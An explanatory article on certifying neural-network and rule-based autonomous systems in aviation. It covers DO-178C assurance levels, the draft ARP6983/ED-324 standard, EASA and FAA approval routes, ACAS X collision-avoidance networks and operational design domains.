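# Formal verification and validation of autonomous systems in defence and aviation

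## What aircraft certification requires and why learned software does not fit it

Formal verification and validation of autonomous systems means showing that software which chooses actions for an aircraft or a weapon meets its specification, and that the specification is right. In aviation it supports certification, an authority's legal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Armed forces have their own airworthiness authorities.

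The methods these authorities accept were developed for software that people write line by line, and they are poorly suited to two newer kinds, learned controllers and reasoning systems. A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that chooses actions based on training rather than hand-written rules. A reasoning system draws conclusions from a rule base, which is a set of explicit if-then rules, and from background knowledge, which is the stored facts, definitions and assumptions about the world that the rules rely on.

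### From hazard to assurance level

Certification begins before anyone writes code. Engineers list what each system on the aircraft does, then ask what would happen if it stopped doing it or did it at the wrong moment. For example, ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing after touchdown to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they stay down on landing, the aircraft needs more runway to stop, and if they rise on final approach, it can lose enough lift to hit the ground. Engineers call each of these a failure condition and grade it by its worst effect.

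*AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on system safety for large aircraft, limits how often a failure condition may occur according to its severity. The assurance levels in the last column come from the industry standards that developers use alongside this guidance.

| Severity | Typical worst effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
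| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The probability is a fleet average, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The top row therefore allows about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft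 has about a hundred different failure conditions that could kill people, so dividing the goal equally among them gives each 10⁻⁹ per hour. The hundred is an assumption and not a count for any particular aircraft, so the target is best read as a convention of the right order of magnitude. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours, so nobody can show compliance by flying the aircraft and counting failures.

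Even if a system meets the probability target, the FAA guidance does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two computers running the same flawed program do not give the protection that two separate hydraulic pumps do, because the same input can make both computers fail at once.

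Engineers can assign a failure rate to a pump because pumps wear out, but software does not. A mistake in a program recurs every time the triggering conditions arise. The guidance therefore separates failures from errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Developers can find errors in simple systems by testing exhaustively. They cannot do this for complex systems, either because no one can determine all the states the system may enter or because there would be too many tests to run. The guidance then lets them rely on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. The worse the possible effect, the more rigorous this work must be, and its degree of rigour is called the assurance level.

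Level A therefore describes the effort put into the software. Software can reach it without anyone having measured that it fails less than once in a billion hours. By convention, regulators and industry accept level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and decades of good service support that convention. That service record comes from hand-written software, so it cannot be assumed to apply to a neural network.

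### From requirement to tested code

Most of the guidance on airborne software discussed below comes from three documents. Industry committees wrote all three, and authorities recognise them as acceptable, but not the only, ways to comply.

ARP4754B covers the aircraft and its systems. Developers who follow it decide which functions the aircraft needs, set safety requirements for them, allocate those requirements to equipment and software, and assign assurance levels. The standard is current, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying it. DO-178C applies to the requirements allocated to software. It sets objectives for planning, requirements, design, coding and testing, 71 of them at level A and 26 at level D. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, explains when a developer may offer mathematical proof as evidence.

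Suppose the system engineers give the software team a requirement that the spoilers deploy only when both main landing-gear legs bear weight. The team refines it into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. The code might be a single condition that raises the spoilers if the left and right legs both bear weight. At every step the team records a trace in both directions, so an auditor can pick any requirement and find the code that implements it, or pick any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. A line with no requirement behind it is a warning sign, because it may do something that no one asked for or assessed.

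The team then writes tests, and it writes them from the requirements and not from the code. Only afterwards does it measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the program those tests actually exercised. DO-178C has three grades of it:

- At level C, the tests must execute every statement at least once. For the spoilers, one landing with both legs loaded does that.
- At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, so the team needs a second test in which the spoilers stay down.
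- At level A, the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. The spoiler code needs three tests: both legs loaded, left leg only, right leg only.

Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, not whether the code is correct. If tests written from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. This inference works because hand-written programs put different behaviour in different places. For example, a program that treats icing differently from clear air normally contains a branch for icing. If no test involves icing, that branch is never executed, and coverage analysis reveals the omission.

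DO-333 allows proof to replace some of the reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the team must justify every assumption in the proof. Since a proof does not run the program, the team also needs another way to show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra. Some testing on the real computer is still required, because a proof covers a model of the program rather than the physical machine on the aircraft.

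### A system that passes verification and fails validation

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are the right ones for the real task. Under the FAA guidance, developers should validate that requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. Formal verification, the strongest form of verification, is a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

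The spoiler code would pass any verification. It has two inputs with two values each, so a proof has just four cases to check to show that the spoilers rise only when both legs bear weight. But if the aircraft lands in a crosswind on a wet runway, with the pilot holding one wing low, one leg can take the weight while the other stays light for several seconds. The spoilers then stay down, as the requirement specifies, and the aircraft can run off the end of the runway.

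In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw and two people died. The aircraft's touchdown logic worked as its designers had specified, but it held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds after the first wheels touched. A proof would not have helped, because it would have shown that the software met a requirement that did not suit that landing. Proofs about learned controllers and rule bases have the same limit, because they establish only the properties someone chose to prove.

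### Where a neural network breaks the method

In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. On 30 April 2021 the committee published its first report, which SAE International issued as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988) and EUROCAE as *ER-022*. The report is a gap analysis that examines whether existing standards for software, hardware and systems are compatible with the way people develop machine learning. It also sets out what a new standard would need, and the committee has since been drafting one.

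SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the committee, contrasts machine learning with the existing approach. That approach assumes that engineers work from knowledge written down as requirements and models, that humans design software for other humans to read and audit, and that source code traces to functional requirements. Machine learning starts from data and produces a design that people cannot directly understand. A machine generates the detailed part of that design, which does not trace to the function's purpose.

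A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts all the weights together until the outputs match the examples well enough. Engineers do not choose individual weights to satisfy particular requirements, and each weight generally affects the output in many situations, which makes it hard to trace weights to requirements. A team can trace the network as a whole to the requirement it serves, but that trace gives an auditor nothing to check, because it does not show which part of the network does what, or whether some part does something nobody wanted.

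Structural coverage works even less well for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. This is because the code is a short loop of multiplications and additions, with perhaps one comparison to decide whether a neuron's sum is negative. One input runs the loop for every neuron, and usually some sums are negative and others are not, so the test covers both outcomes of the comparison. Coverage therefore can't reveal that a test campaign omitted icing, because the code has no icing branch that would remain unexecuted.

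Measuring coverage by patterns of active and inactive neurons, instead of lines of code, does not make thorough testing feasible. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, around 10⁹⁰. Many of them can never occur, but no test campaign will reach more than a small fraction of the rest.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, add further concerns from the committee's list. Requirements become hard to state because the training data partly defines the intended behaviour. This blurs the line between verification and validation. If the examples never include a wet runway in a crosswind, the omission works like a faulty requirement, and a network that matches its examples perfectly will share the fault. The network's behaviour is also hard to predict in conditions that the data does not represent. Finally, teams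 usually train a network on powerful computers with one set of software tools, then run it on a small avionics computer with another, which can introduce slight numerical differences.

Once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, an ordinary network returns the same output for the same input, like any other program. As the same paper stresses, its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Randomness is not on the list, although people often give it as the reason networks are hard to certify. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from reading the network what it will output across the whole range of inputs.

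The gap analysis argues from the text of the standards and the structure of networks, not from experiments. That is enough for its claims about traceability and coverage, because anyone can check the argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the committee's concerns, but they conclude only that traditional methods are "not sufficient on their own", so these methods could still be used alongside something new. The gap also depends on the software level. At level D, DO-178C requires no structural coverage and no trace from detailed requirements to source code, so a network in a low-stakes advisory function conflicts with much less of the standard than one that could bring an aircraft down.

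### Where a rule base breaks it

The committee's proposed remedies concern machine learning. Reasoning systems have received less attention from regulators, perhaps because they look so much like ordinary software. EASA (2026) did not extend its draft guidance on artificial intelligence to "symbolic AI", its term for systems that reason from explicit logic and knowledge, until June 2026. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the draft, the agency distinguishes these systems from conventional programs, in which people write every rule into the code and each rule is traceable. In a reasoning system, an inference engine, the program that applies the rules, draws its own conclusions from the knowledge base.

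A small example makes the difference concrete. Imagine a system that chooses where an uncrewed aircraft should land:

- If a runway is shorter than the landing distance the aircraft needs, the runway is unsuitable.
- If every runway at an airport is unsuitable, the airport is unavailable.
- If the planned destination is unavailable, divert to the nearest airport that is available.

Anyone can read these rules, and an engineer can trace each one to a requirement, which is far harder with a neural network. But a decision such as diverting to a coastal airfield is not written in any single rule. It results from the rules acting together on stored facts such as runway lengths. If one length is out of date, the system can reach a dangerous conclusion even though every rule is right and the engine applied them all correctly.

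Coverage is misleading here, much as it is for networks. DO-178C would examine the code of the inference engine, and a handful of rules may be enough to execute every line of it. Full coverage then shows that the tests exercised the engine thoroughly, but it shows almost nothing about the several hundred rules the engine will use in service. Testing the rules one at a time does not help much either, because the trouble comes from combinations. Just 40 yes-or-no facts can describe about a trillion different situations, and a pair of rules may contradict each other in only a few of them. Still, the rules are explicit logical statements, so engineers can search them for contradictions mechanically, which they cannot do with a table of weights.

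### ACAS X

Much of the research on certifying neural networks has used ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, as its test case. This family of systems warns of a possible collision with another aircraft and advises a manoeuvre to prevent it. Its designers intend it to succeed TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in use on airliners, which often raises false alarms. ACAS Xa gives vertical advice, such as to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds horizontal advice, such as to turn left or right.

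The advice comes from tables that engineers compute in advance. They model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities, and each outcome carries a reward or a cost. An algorithm called dynamic programming then works out a score for every possible piece of advice in every situation on a grid. In flight the system estimates the current situation, looks up the scores and issues the advice with the highest one:

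advice = arg maxₐ Q(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible piece of advice and Q is the score. In the horizontal case, s consists of the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The simplified research version has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

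Such tables grow quickly because every additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source vertical system modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. Its grid has 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 41 values for the time remaining. That makes 4,053,465 situations for each of nine previous advisories, and each situation has nine scores, so the table holds roughly 330 million numbers. This is a cut-down model, and the full specifications cover state spaces up to ten thousand times as large.

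Christensen and colleagues put the raw output of the computation for the real system at hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned out the horizontal ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it still took up more than two gigabytes. The paper's benchmark, a flight management computer from GE Aerospace, has 512 megabytes of memory in its latest versions.

Researchers tried to compress the tables by training neural networks to reproduce the scores. A typical network in this work has five hidden layers of fifty neurons and stores about 11,000 numbers. It would replace the part of the vertical table that covers one previous advisory, which holds about 36 million numbers.

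A network that compresses the table does not reproduce it exactly. At some grid points it may give the wrong advisory the highest score, and between grid points its output can vary in ways that no one has inspected. A wrong advisory can send an aircraft towards the intruder. An engineer can look up what the table will advise at any grid point and investigate why, but using the network brings back the earlier problems with weights and coverage, in a function whose failure could be catastrophic.

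ACAS X also suits research because its table gives the network an exact requirement. Christensen and colleagues state this requirement as agreement with the table's advice for every situation on the grid, which a computer can check point by point. Researchers have also proved properties of early ACAS Xu networks over whole regions of inputs. These results carry over only so far, because a network that finds a runway in camera images has no such table, and nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible picture. Even for ACAS X, checking agreement with the table is only verification. The table rests on a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond to advice, and if that model is wrong about some kind of encounter, a perfect copy of the table will give the wrong advice there too.

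## Choosing an approval route and an assurance level

Before anyone trains a network, an applicant has to establish how severe its worst failure could be and which authority will assess it. Severity comes first because it can rule out approval altogether. Engineers set the assurance level from the usual hazard assessment of the function. At levels D and C, applicants have a path to approval in both Europe and the United States, though it is slow and partly improvised. At levels B and A, the draft industry standard does not apply, EASA has said it will not accept applications for now, and the FAA's best-documented project offers little help because it is at level D.

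Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level solely because the network is a small part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not allow one in that project.

Whether the AI is used in flight also affects the approval route. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) separates systems that support operations from tools that organisations use in their own work. If people fully and independently verify what a tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own. A network that drafts test cases for engineers to check is therefore a far easier project than one on the flight deck.

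### The draft industry standard

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard for machine learning, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. It would sit between ARP4754B and DO-178C, neither of which would change.

The new standard's basic unit is the machine learning constituent. In their August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE defined it as a bounded set of one or more models, plus the data processing they need to run, that the applicant treats as a single entity for assurance.

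In a camera system that finds runways, some code crops and rescales each image, a network estimates where the corners of the runway are, and more code turns those corners into an outline on a display. If images are rescaled differently on the aircraft than in training, the network receives pictures unlike any it learned from. The constituent therefore includes the network and the processing on either side of it, but not the camera or the display.

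A machine-learning constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware or form part of a single piece. The team follows the existing standards outside the constituent's boundary and supplies learning assurance inside it, which is evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model are good enough. After training, the model becomes code on an avionics computer, and DO-178C applies to that code.

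At the handover, the team has to check the assembled flight version as a whole. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checking it piece by piece cannot confirm that it still behaves like the trained model. If half the calculation runs on a graphics processor and half on the main processor, each half can pass its own tests while the combination gives slightly different answers from the trained model.

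As presented in August 2025, the first issue covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It went no higher than level C. It applied to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground-based air traffic control equipment, but left out cyber security and human factors. The committee left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, for a second issue.

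The standard has not yet been published. A first ballot at SAE International closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

Nothing on that page indicates a wider scope. EUROCAE plans a separate gap analysis on reinforcement learning for June 2027, which suggests that the first issue will still leave it out. On the maximum assurance level, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The collection of use cases is also due in June 2027, so the first applicants will have to interpret the standard without it.

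### EASA's route

European law pushes EASA towards general rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI. Under Article 108, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, these requirements "shall be taken into account" when the EU adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet them through aviation rules, once those rules exist. The details may still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)*, 2026).

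EASA is writing its AI rules for aviation in two steps. On 10 November 2025 it published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment. It proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The second proposal is meant to apply this framework to the rules of each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic control.

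EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026. In September of that year, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Until the second proposal takes effect, applicants have a good idea of what EASA will want but no finished rule to comply with.

In the meantime, projects proceed by special condition, a requirement that an authority writes for one project when its standard specifications do not cover a new feature. The UK CAA says in *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* that it needed one because the specifications for small aeroplanes have no adequate provisions for machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA has already used this approach with several manufacturers, and they expected the first formal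 approvals by the end of 2025.

EASA bases its special conditions on its Concept Paper, a guidance document with no legal force. The latest final version is Issue 02, from March 2024. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, systems that reason from stored knowledge, and advanced automation.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the four parts of the draft. An applicant always begins with a full trustworthiness analysis, which classifies the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. The other three parts are AI assurance, human-centred design, and measures to reduce the risks of automation that runs with little or no human oversight. How thoroughly the applicant must address these three depends on how critical the system is and how much authority it has. AI assurance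 follows a W-shaped process, which adds a cycle for data and training to the usual cycle of design and testing. AI assurance also requires two kinds of explainability, one for engineers and investigators and a simpler one for the crew.

The Concept Paper sorts systems by how much authority they take over from people. The examples here are illustrative, not EASA's.

| AI level | Division of authority | Example |
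|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting recorded sensor data |
| 1A | The system improves what a person perceives | Outlining a runway on a display |
| 1B | The system helps a person choose, and the person decides | Recommending a cruising altitude |
| 2A | The system acts automatically towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Flying an avoidance turn while a remote pilot supervises |
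| 2B | The system and the person share a goal and work as a team | Dividing tasks with a pilot and renegotiating them in flight |
| 3A | The system has full authority, and a person steps in when alerted | Flying a cargo route with a remote supervisor on call |
| 3B | The system has full authority with no human involved | Flying the same route with no supervisor |

AI levels and assurance levels measure different things. Software that outlines the runway on a display stays at AI level 1A in any weather. In clear air the pilot can see the real runway and ignore a bad outline, so the possible harm is small. In fog the pilot may have to rely on the outline, so the same software could need a much higher assurance level.

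### Credit for preventing accidents

Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system may cause when it fails, but not the accidents it may prevent. Proposed Issue 03 would change this with a "net safety benefit" credit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that an applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could develop it one assurance level lower than its failures would normally require. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum, and an EASA governance board would decide each case.

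Suppose a fleet would have ten runway accidents, and a warning system would prevent six and cause one. The fleet then has five accidents instead of ten, but a traditional assessment counts only the one the system caused. With the credit, the developer does less rigorous work and may leave in errors that a stricter process would have caught. If the system now causes three accidents, the fleet is still better off, with seven. If it causes more than six, it does more harm than good, and the credit has removed some of the work that might have revealed this.

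The argument for the credit therefore depends on how well anyone can estimate the benefit before the system enters service. The draft gives one source of data, "shadow operations", in which the system runs during real flights to gather experience. These flights can show how often a warning would have been right. But a warning system helps or harms through the way crews respond to it, which shadow flights cannot measure if nobody acts on the output.

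The one-level credit would also bring a level B function down to level C, where EASA accepts learned components. Before building a project around this, an applicant should settle with EASA whether the credit can get past the exclusion of level B. For level A functions, the limit on catastrophic failures seems to rule it out.

### The FAA's route

The FAA has no equivalent of NPA 2025-07. It starts from the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which sets out principles and leaves the detailed methods to individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven of these principles. Applicants should use existing processes unless these clearly fall short, and the people who design a system, never the AI itself, remain accountable for it. The FAA separates "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and will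 approve learned systems first. It wants to begin with narrow, low-criticality functions and gain experience where less is at stake, for example on uncrewed or cargo aircraft. Under the remaining principles, the FAA favours industry standards and insists on evidence of safety.

In practice, an applicant asks for an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the applicant set out a new certification question and agree how to answer it. Collins Aerospace did this for a function that recommends a cruising altitude, in which a compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function was at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

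Collins first sent the FAA a description of the network and the conditions it was meant for, the training data and process, and the test results. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The approved issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Cofer, who described the project with two co-authors, works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The project is good evidence that the process can lead to an agreement, but it provides much less evidence about level C, where DO-178C has more requirements and a wrong output can do real damage.

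Since the roadmap, the FAA has used technical meetings with industry to explain what it expects applicants to measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues give six characteristics of a trained model:

- precision, or how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both inside the conditions it was designed for and outside them
- expected error in use
- the level of statistical confidence in its outputs
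- sensitivity, or how much a small change in the input alters the output
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

An applicant would turn each of these into a requirement and then show that the finished system meets it. For the runway system, a sensitivity requirement might limit how far the outline can shift when the image darkens slightly.

### Where the two authorities differ

EASA wants its framework in place before it approves many systems, while the FAA wants to approve a few and generalise from them. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes the difficulty of aligning the two agencies to their very different rulemaking processes. They also disagree about evidence. The FAA objects that ED-324 focuses on how a team develops a model and includes too little on evaluating the model that flies. EASA has worried mainly about timing,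 because it wants the standard ready to support its own rules. The delay from June to the end of 2026 shows that this worry was justified.

For an applicant, the disagreement between the two authorities is smaller than it looks. EASA's guidance also requires performance tests on independent data, and the FAA asked Collins how it trained the network. A team that keeps full records of its data and training and also measures the finished model will have most of what either authority wants. But it cannot count on a single approval, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost of separate approvals could keep the technology off aircraft altogether.

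The FAA belonged to the group that helped EASA draft NPA 2025-07, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In June 2026 the two authorities agreed to harmonise approval pathways for new technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). These commitments to cooperate do not yet give applicants a shared method. The record on ordinary rules is also a reason for caution. Discrepancies between the two sets of standards have slowly grown despite a 2008 bilateral agreement, according to AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026).

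### A runway aid and a collision-avoidance controller

Suppose one company has two products. The first is the runway system, which draws an outline on the pilot's display during approaches in daylight and good visibility. The second is a neural network that has been trained to reproduce the ACAS Xu table and automatically turns an uncrewed aircraft away from other traffic.

A wrong outline could distract the pilot or draw the aircraft off course late in the approach. Because the pilot can see the runway and has other instruments, the company's hazard assessment might class this as a major failure condition, which gives level C. This classification depends on the restriction to good visibility. If the company later wants to sell the product for landing in fog, it has to repeat the assessment and will probably no longer be able to use the same approval route.

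A wrong turn by the second product could cause a collision with an airliner. This failure is classified as catastrophic, so the network needs assurance level A. If other protections reduced the classification to hazardous, the network would still need level B.

| | Runway aid | Collision-avoidance network |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | C | A, or at best B |
| Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | In scope | Outside scope because of its level |
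| EASA | Special condition based on the Concept Paper | Not accepted for now |
| FAA | Issue paper, one level above the Collins project | No fixed ceiling in the roadmap's principles, but far from the low-criticality start they call for |

The draft standard excludes the second product only because of its assurance level. The network is trained on a table of known correct answers and does not change in flight, so it counts as supervised learning and would otherwise qualify. A controller trained by reinforcement learning would also be excluded because of its training technique. EASA's rules also consider the division of authority. If no remote pilot supervises the aircraft, the system is at AI level 3, which NPA 2025-07 does not cover.

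The company could instead leave out the network and use the table directly. Software that looks up stored scores is conventional, and engineers can trace and test it under DO-178C. In March 2025 the EU amended its rules so that aeroplanes in European airspace can carry ACAS Xa, the version of the system for crewed aircraft, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026). So the obstacle is the learned component rather than automated collision advice itself. However, the table takes more memory, which was the reason for training a network.

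Researchers have worked on both kinds of product. Christensen and colleagues cite a runway sign classifier designed to be certifiable at level C, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites a study that applied the draft standard to an exact implementation of ACAS Xu. Such studies can show whether the standard's objectives make sense for a high-criticality function, but they do not give anyone permission to fly one.

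### Is level C the right ceiling?

The committee defends the ceiling as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's reasons are that aviation has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it at the highest levels.

Arithmetic supports them. The thousand-aircraft fleet from the earlier example flies three million hours a year, so a major failure condition at its permitted rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur about thirty times a year. If a learned component failed more often than its developers expected, the operator would have a good chance of noticing within months, probably without any deaths. A hazardous condition at 10⁻⁷ would occur about once in three years and a catastrophic one at 10⁻⁹ about once in three centuries, so an underestimate of either rate could go unnoticed until an accident.

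One argument against the ceiling is that it keeps learned components out of the jobs where they could save the most lives. Bezzecchi and colleagues give perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. A runway detector is most useful in fog, when the pilot cannot see, but its failure is also most dangerous then. A detector used only in clear weather is easier to approve but much less useful. Collision avoidance has the same problem because a system that can prevent a collision can usually also cause one.

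The ceiling also ignores the quality of the evidence. A computer can check the ACAS Xu network against its table. A runway network has no such reference, yet it has an approval route and the ACAS Xu network does not. An authority can fairly reply that agreement at the grid points leaves the space between them unchecked, and that a collision is far worse than a misplaced runway outline. Those are reasons to set stricter requirements for the ACAS Xu network, but at present no amount of evidence would bring it within the standard.

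Experience at level C may not settle the matter either. Regulators would learn a lot from years of good altitude recommendations about managing training data and moving models onto avionics computers, but little about whether a network gives safe advice when two aircraft are twenty seconds apart. The ceiling is reasonable for a first issue, especially for networks that work from images. It is hardest to defend for small networks with a complete specification, where the case for an exception depends on what a mathematical proof can establish about every input, including those between the grid points.

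## Defining the operating conditions and checking the training data

Nobody can trace a network's weights to individual requirements, so EASA has applicants trace the conditions in which the aircraft will fly to the conditions the network must handle. They then trace those conditions to the data that represent them, and finally to the network's measured performance on data not used in training. This work is the core of learning assurance, which aims to find and correct errors in the data and the training.

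### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For the runway aid described earlier, the steps would be:

1. Concept of operations: the company describes who will use the outline, for what, and which decisions stay with the pilot.
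2. Operational domain: it lists the conditions in which the whole system must work, such as daylight approaches to paved runways.
3. Operational design domain (ODD): it turns that list into conditions for the machine-learning constituent alone, such as ranges of image brightness and blur.
4. Data requirements: it decides how accurate, traceable and complete the images and labels must be, then collects images that comply.
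5. Training: it adjusts the weights on a training set and uses a separate validation set to choose between candidate networks.
6. Verification of the trained model: it measures the chosen network on a test set that played no part in training.
7. Implementation: it converts the network into a version that runs on the avionics computer.
8. Verification on the target hardware: it tests the converted version on that computer.

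Later steps can force changes to earlier ones. If the network fails when the sun is low behind the runway, the company can collect more images taken in low sun or remove that condition from the ODD. Removing it creates a new requirement, because something must then stop the pilot from relying on the outline at sunset. EASA wants such requirements sent back to the engineers who did the safety assessment, since they may have assumed the system would work all day.

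### Operating conditions for collision avoidance

EASA sets the objectives for these steps but leaves the method to the applicant. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, propose a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) and try it on an open-source collision-avoidance system. In their concept of operations, the system gives last-resort advice, and the pilot checks that the advice is safe before following it. The two aircraft do not coordinate their manoeuvres.

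Their operational domain is a table in which each line includes or excludes a condition. If a condition is missing, the team is assuming that it does not affect the system and must validate that assumption. The right-hand column below gives the ranges that Christensen and colleagues report for the tables their networks learn from.

| Condition | Operational domain of the whole system | Range in the networks' tables |
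|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Relative altitude only, −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Horizontal: always 200 ft/s (118 knots) for both aircraft |
| Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Vertical: −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min |
| Distance to intruder | Radio reception to at least 20 nautical miles | Horizontal: 0 to 56,000 ft (9 nautical miles) |
| Time to closest approach | Not listed | Vertical: 0 to 40 s; horizontal: 0 to 60 s |
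| Traffic density | Up to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile | Not an input |
| Own aircraft's performance | Can climb or descend at 2,000 ft/min and turn at 3° per second | Not an input |
| Excluded | Adverse weather, terrain, structures | Not an input |

The vertical network's ODD excludes absolute altitude because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. The limits of that difference follow from the other ranges. If both aircraft move towards each other's altitude at 6,000 feet per minute for 40 seconds, they close 8,000 feet, which is the limit in the table. The ODD includes flight rules, although they are not a numerical input to the network, because they influence how aircraft behave and therefore how often each situation arises. It excludes terrain because another system warns of it. For each remaining condition, Werner and colleagues also record the expected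 distribution of values and, where possible, the sensor that supplies them.

The training data have a serious gap. The whole system must work at up to 600 knots, but the horizontal networks were trained only on encounters at a single speed, far below an airliner's cruising speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the full operating range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, instead of 53,792. An applicant would have to build that larger table or restrict the product to slow aircraft.

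Excluding a condition from the operational domain does not prevent it from occurring. The DLR system detects other traffic only through ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which aircraft report their own position and speed. An intruder with a broken transmitter is outside the operational domain, and the system cannot detect it.

The list of conditions is also hard to check. EASA relies on review by subject-matter experts, and Werner and colleagues concede that sorting conditions into physical ranges and influences on behaviour depends partly on the developers' judgement. They report that their ODD is more detailed than others for the same function, but do not show that the extra detail would catch more hazards. Christensen and colleagues use a simpler ODD, which they treat as equivalent to a list of the network's inputs for their purpose. This is reasonable for copying a table, whose contents do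 not depend on the weather, but would not be enough for judging whether the table's advice suits real traffic.

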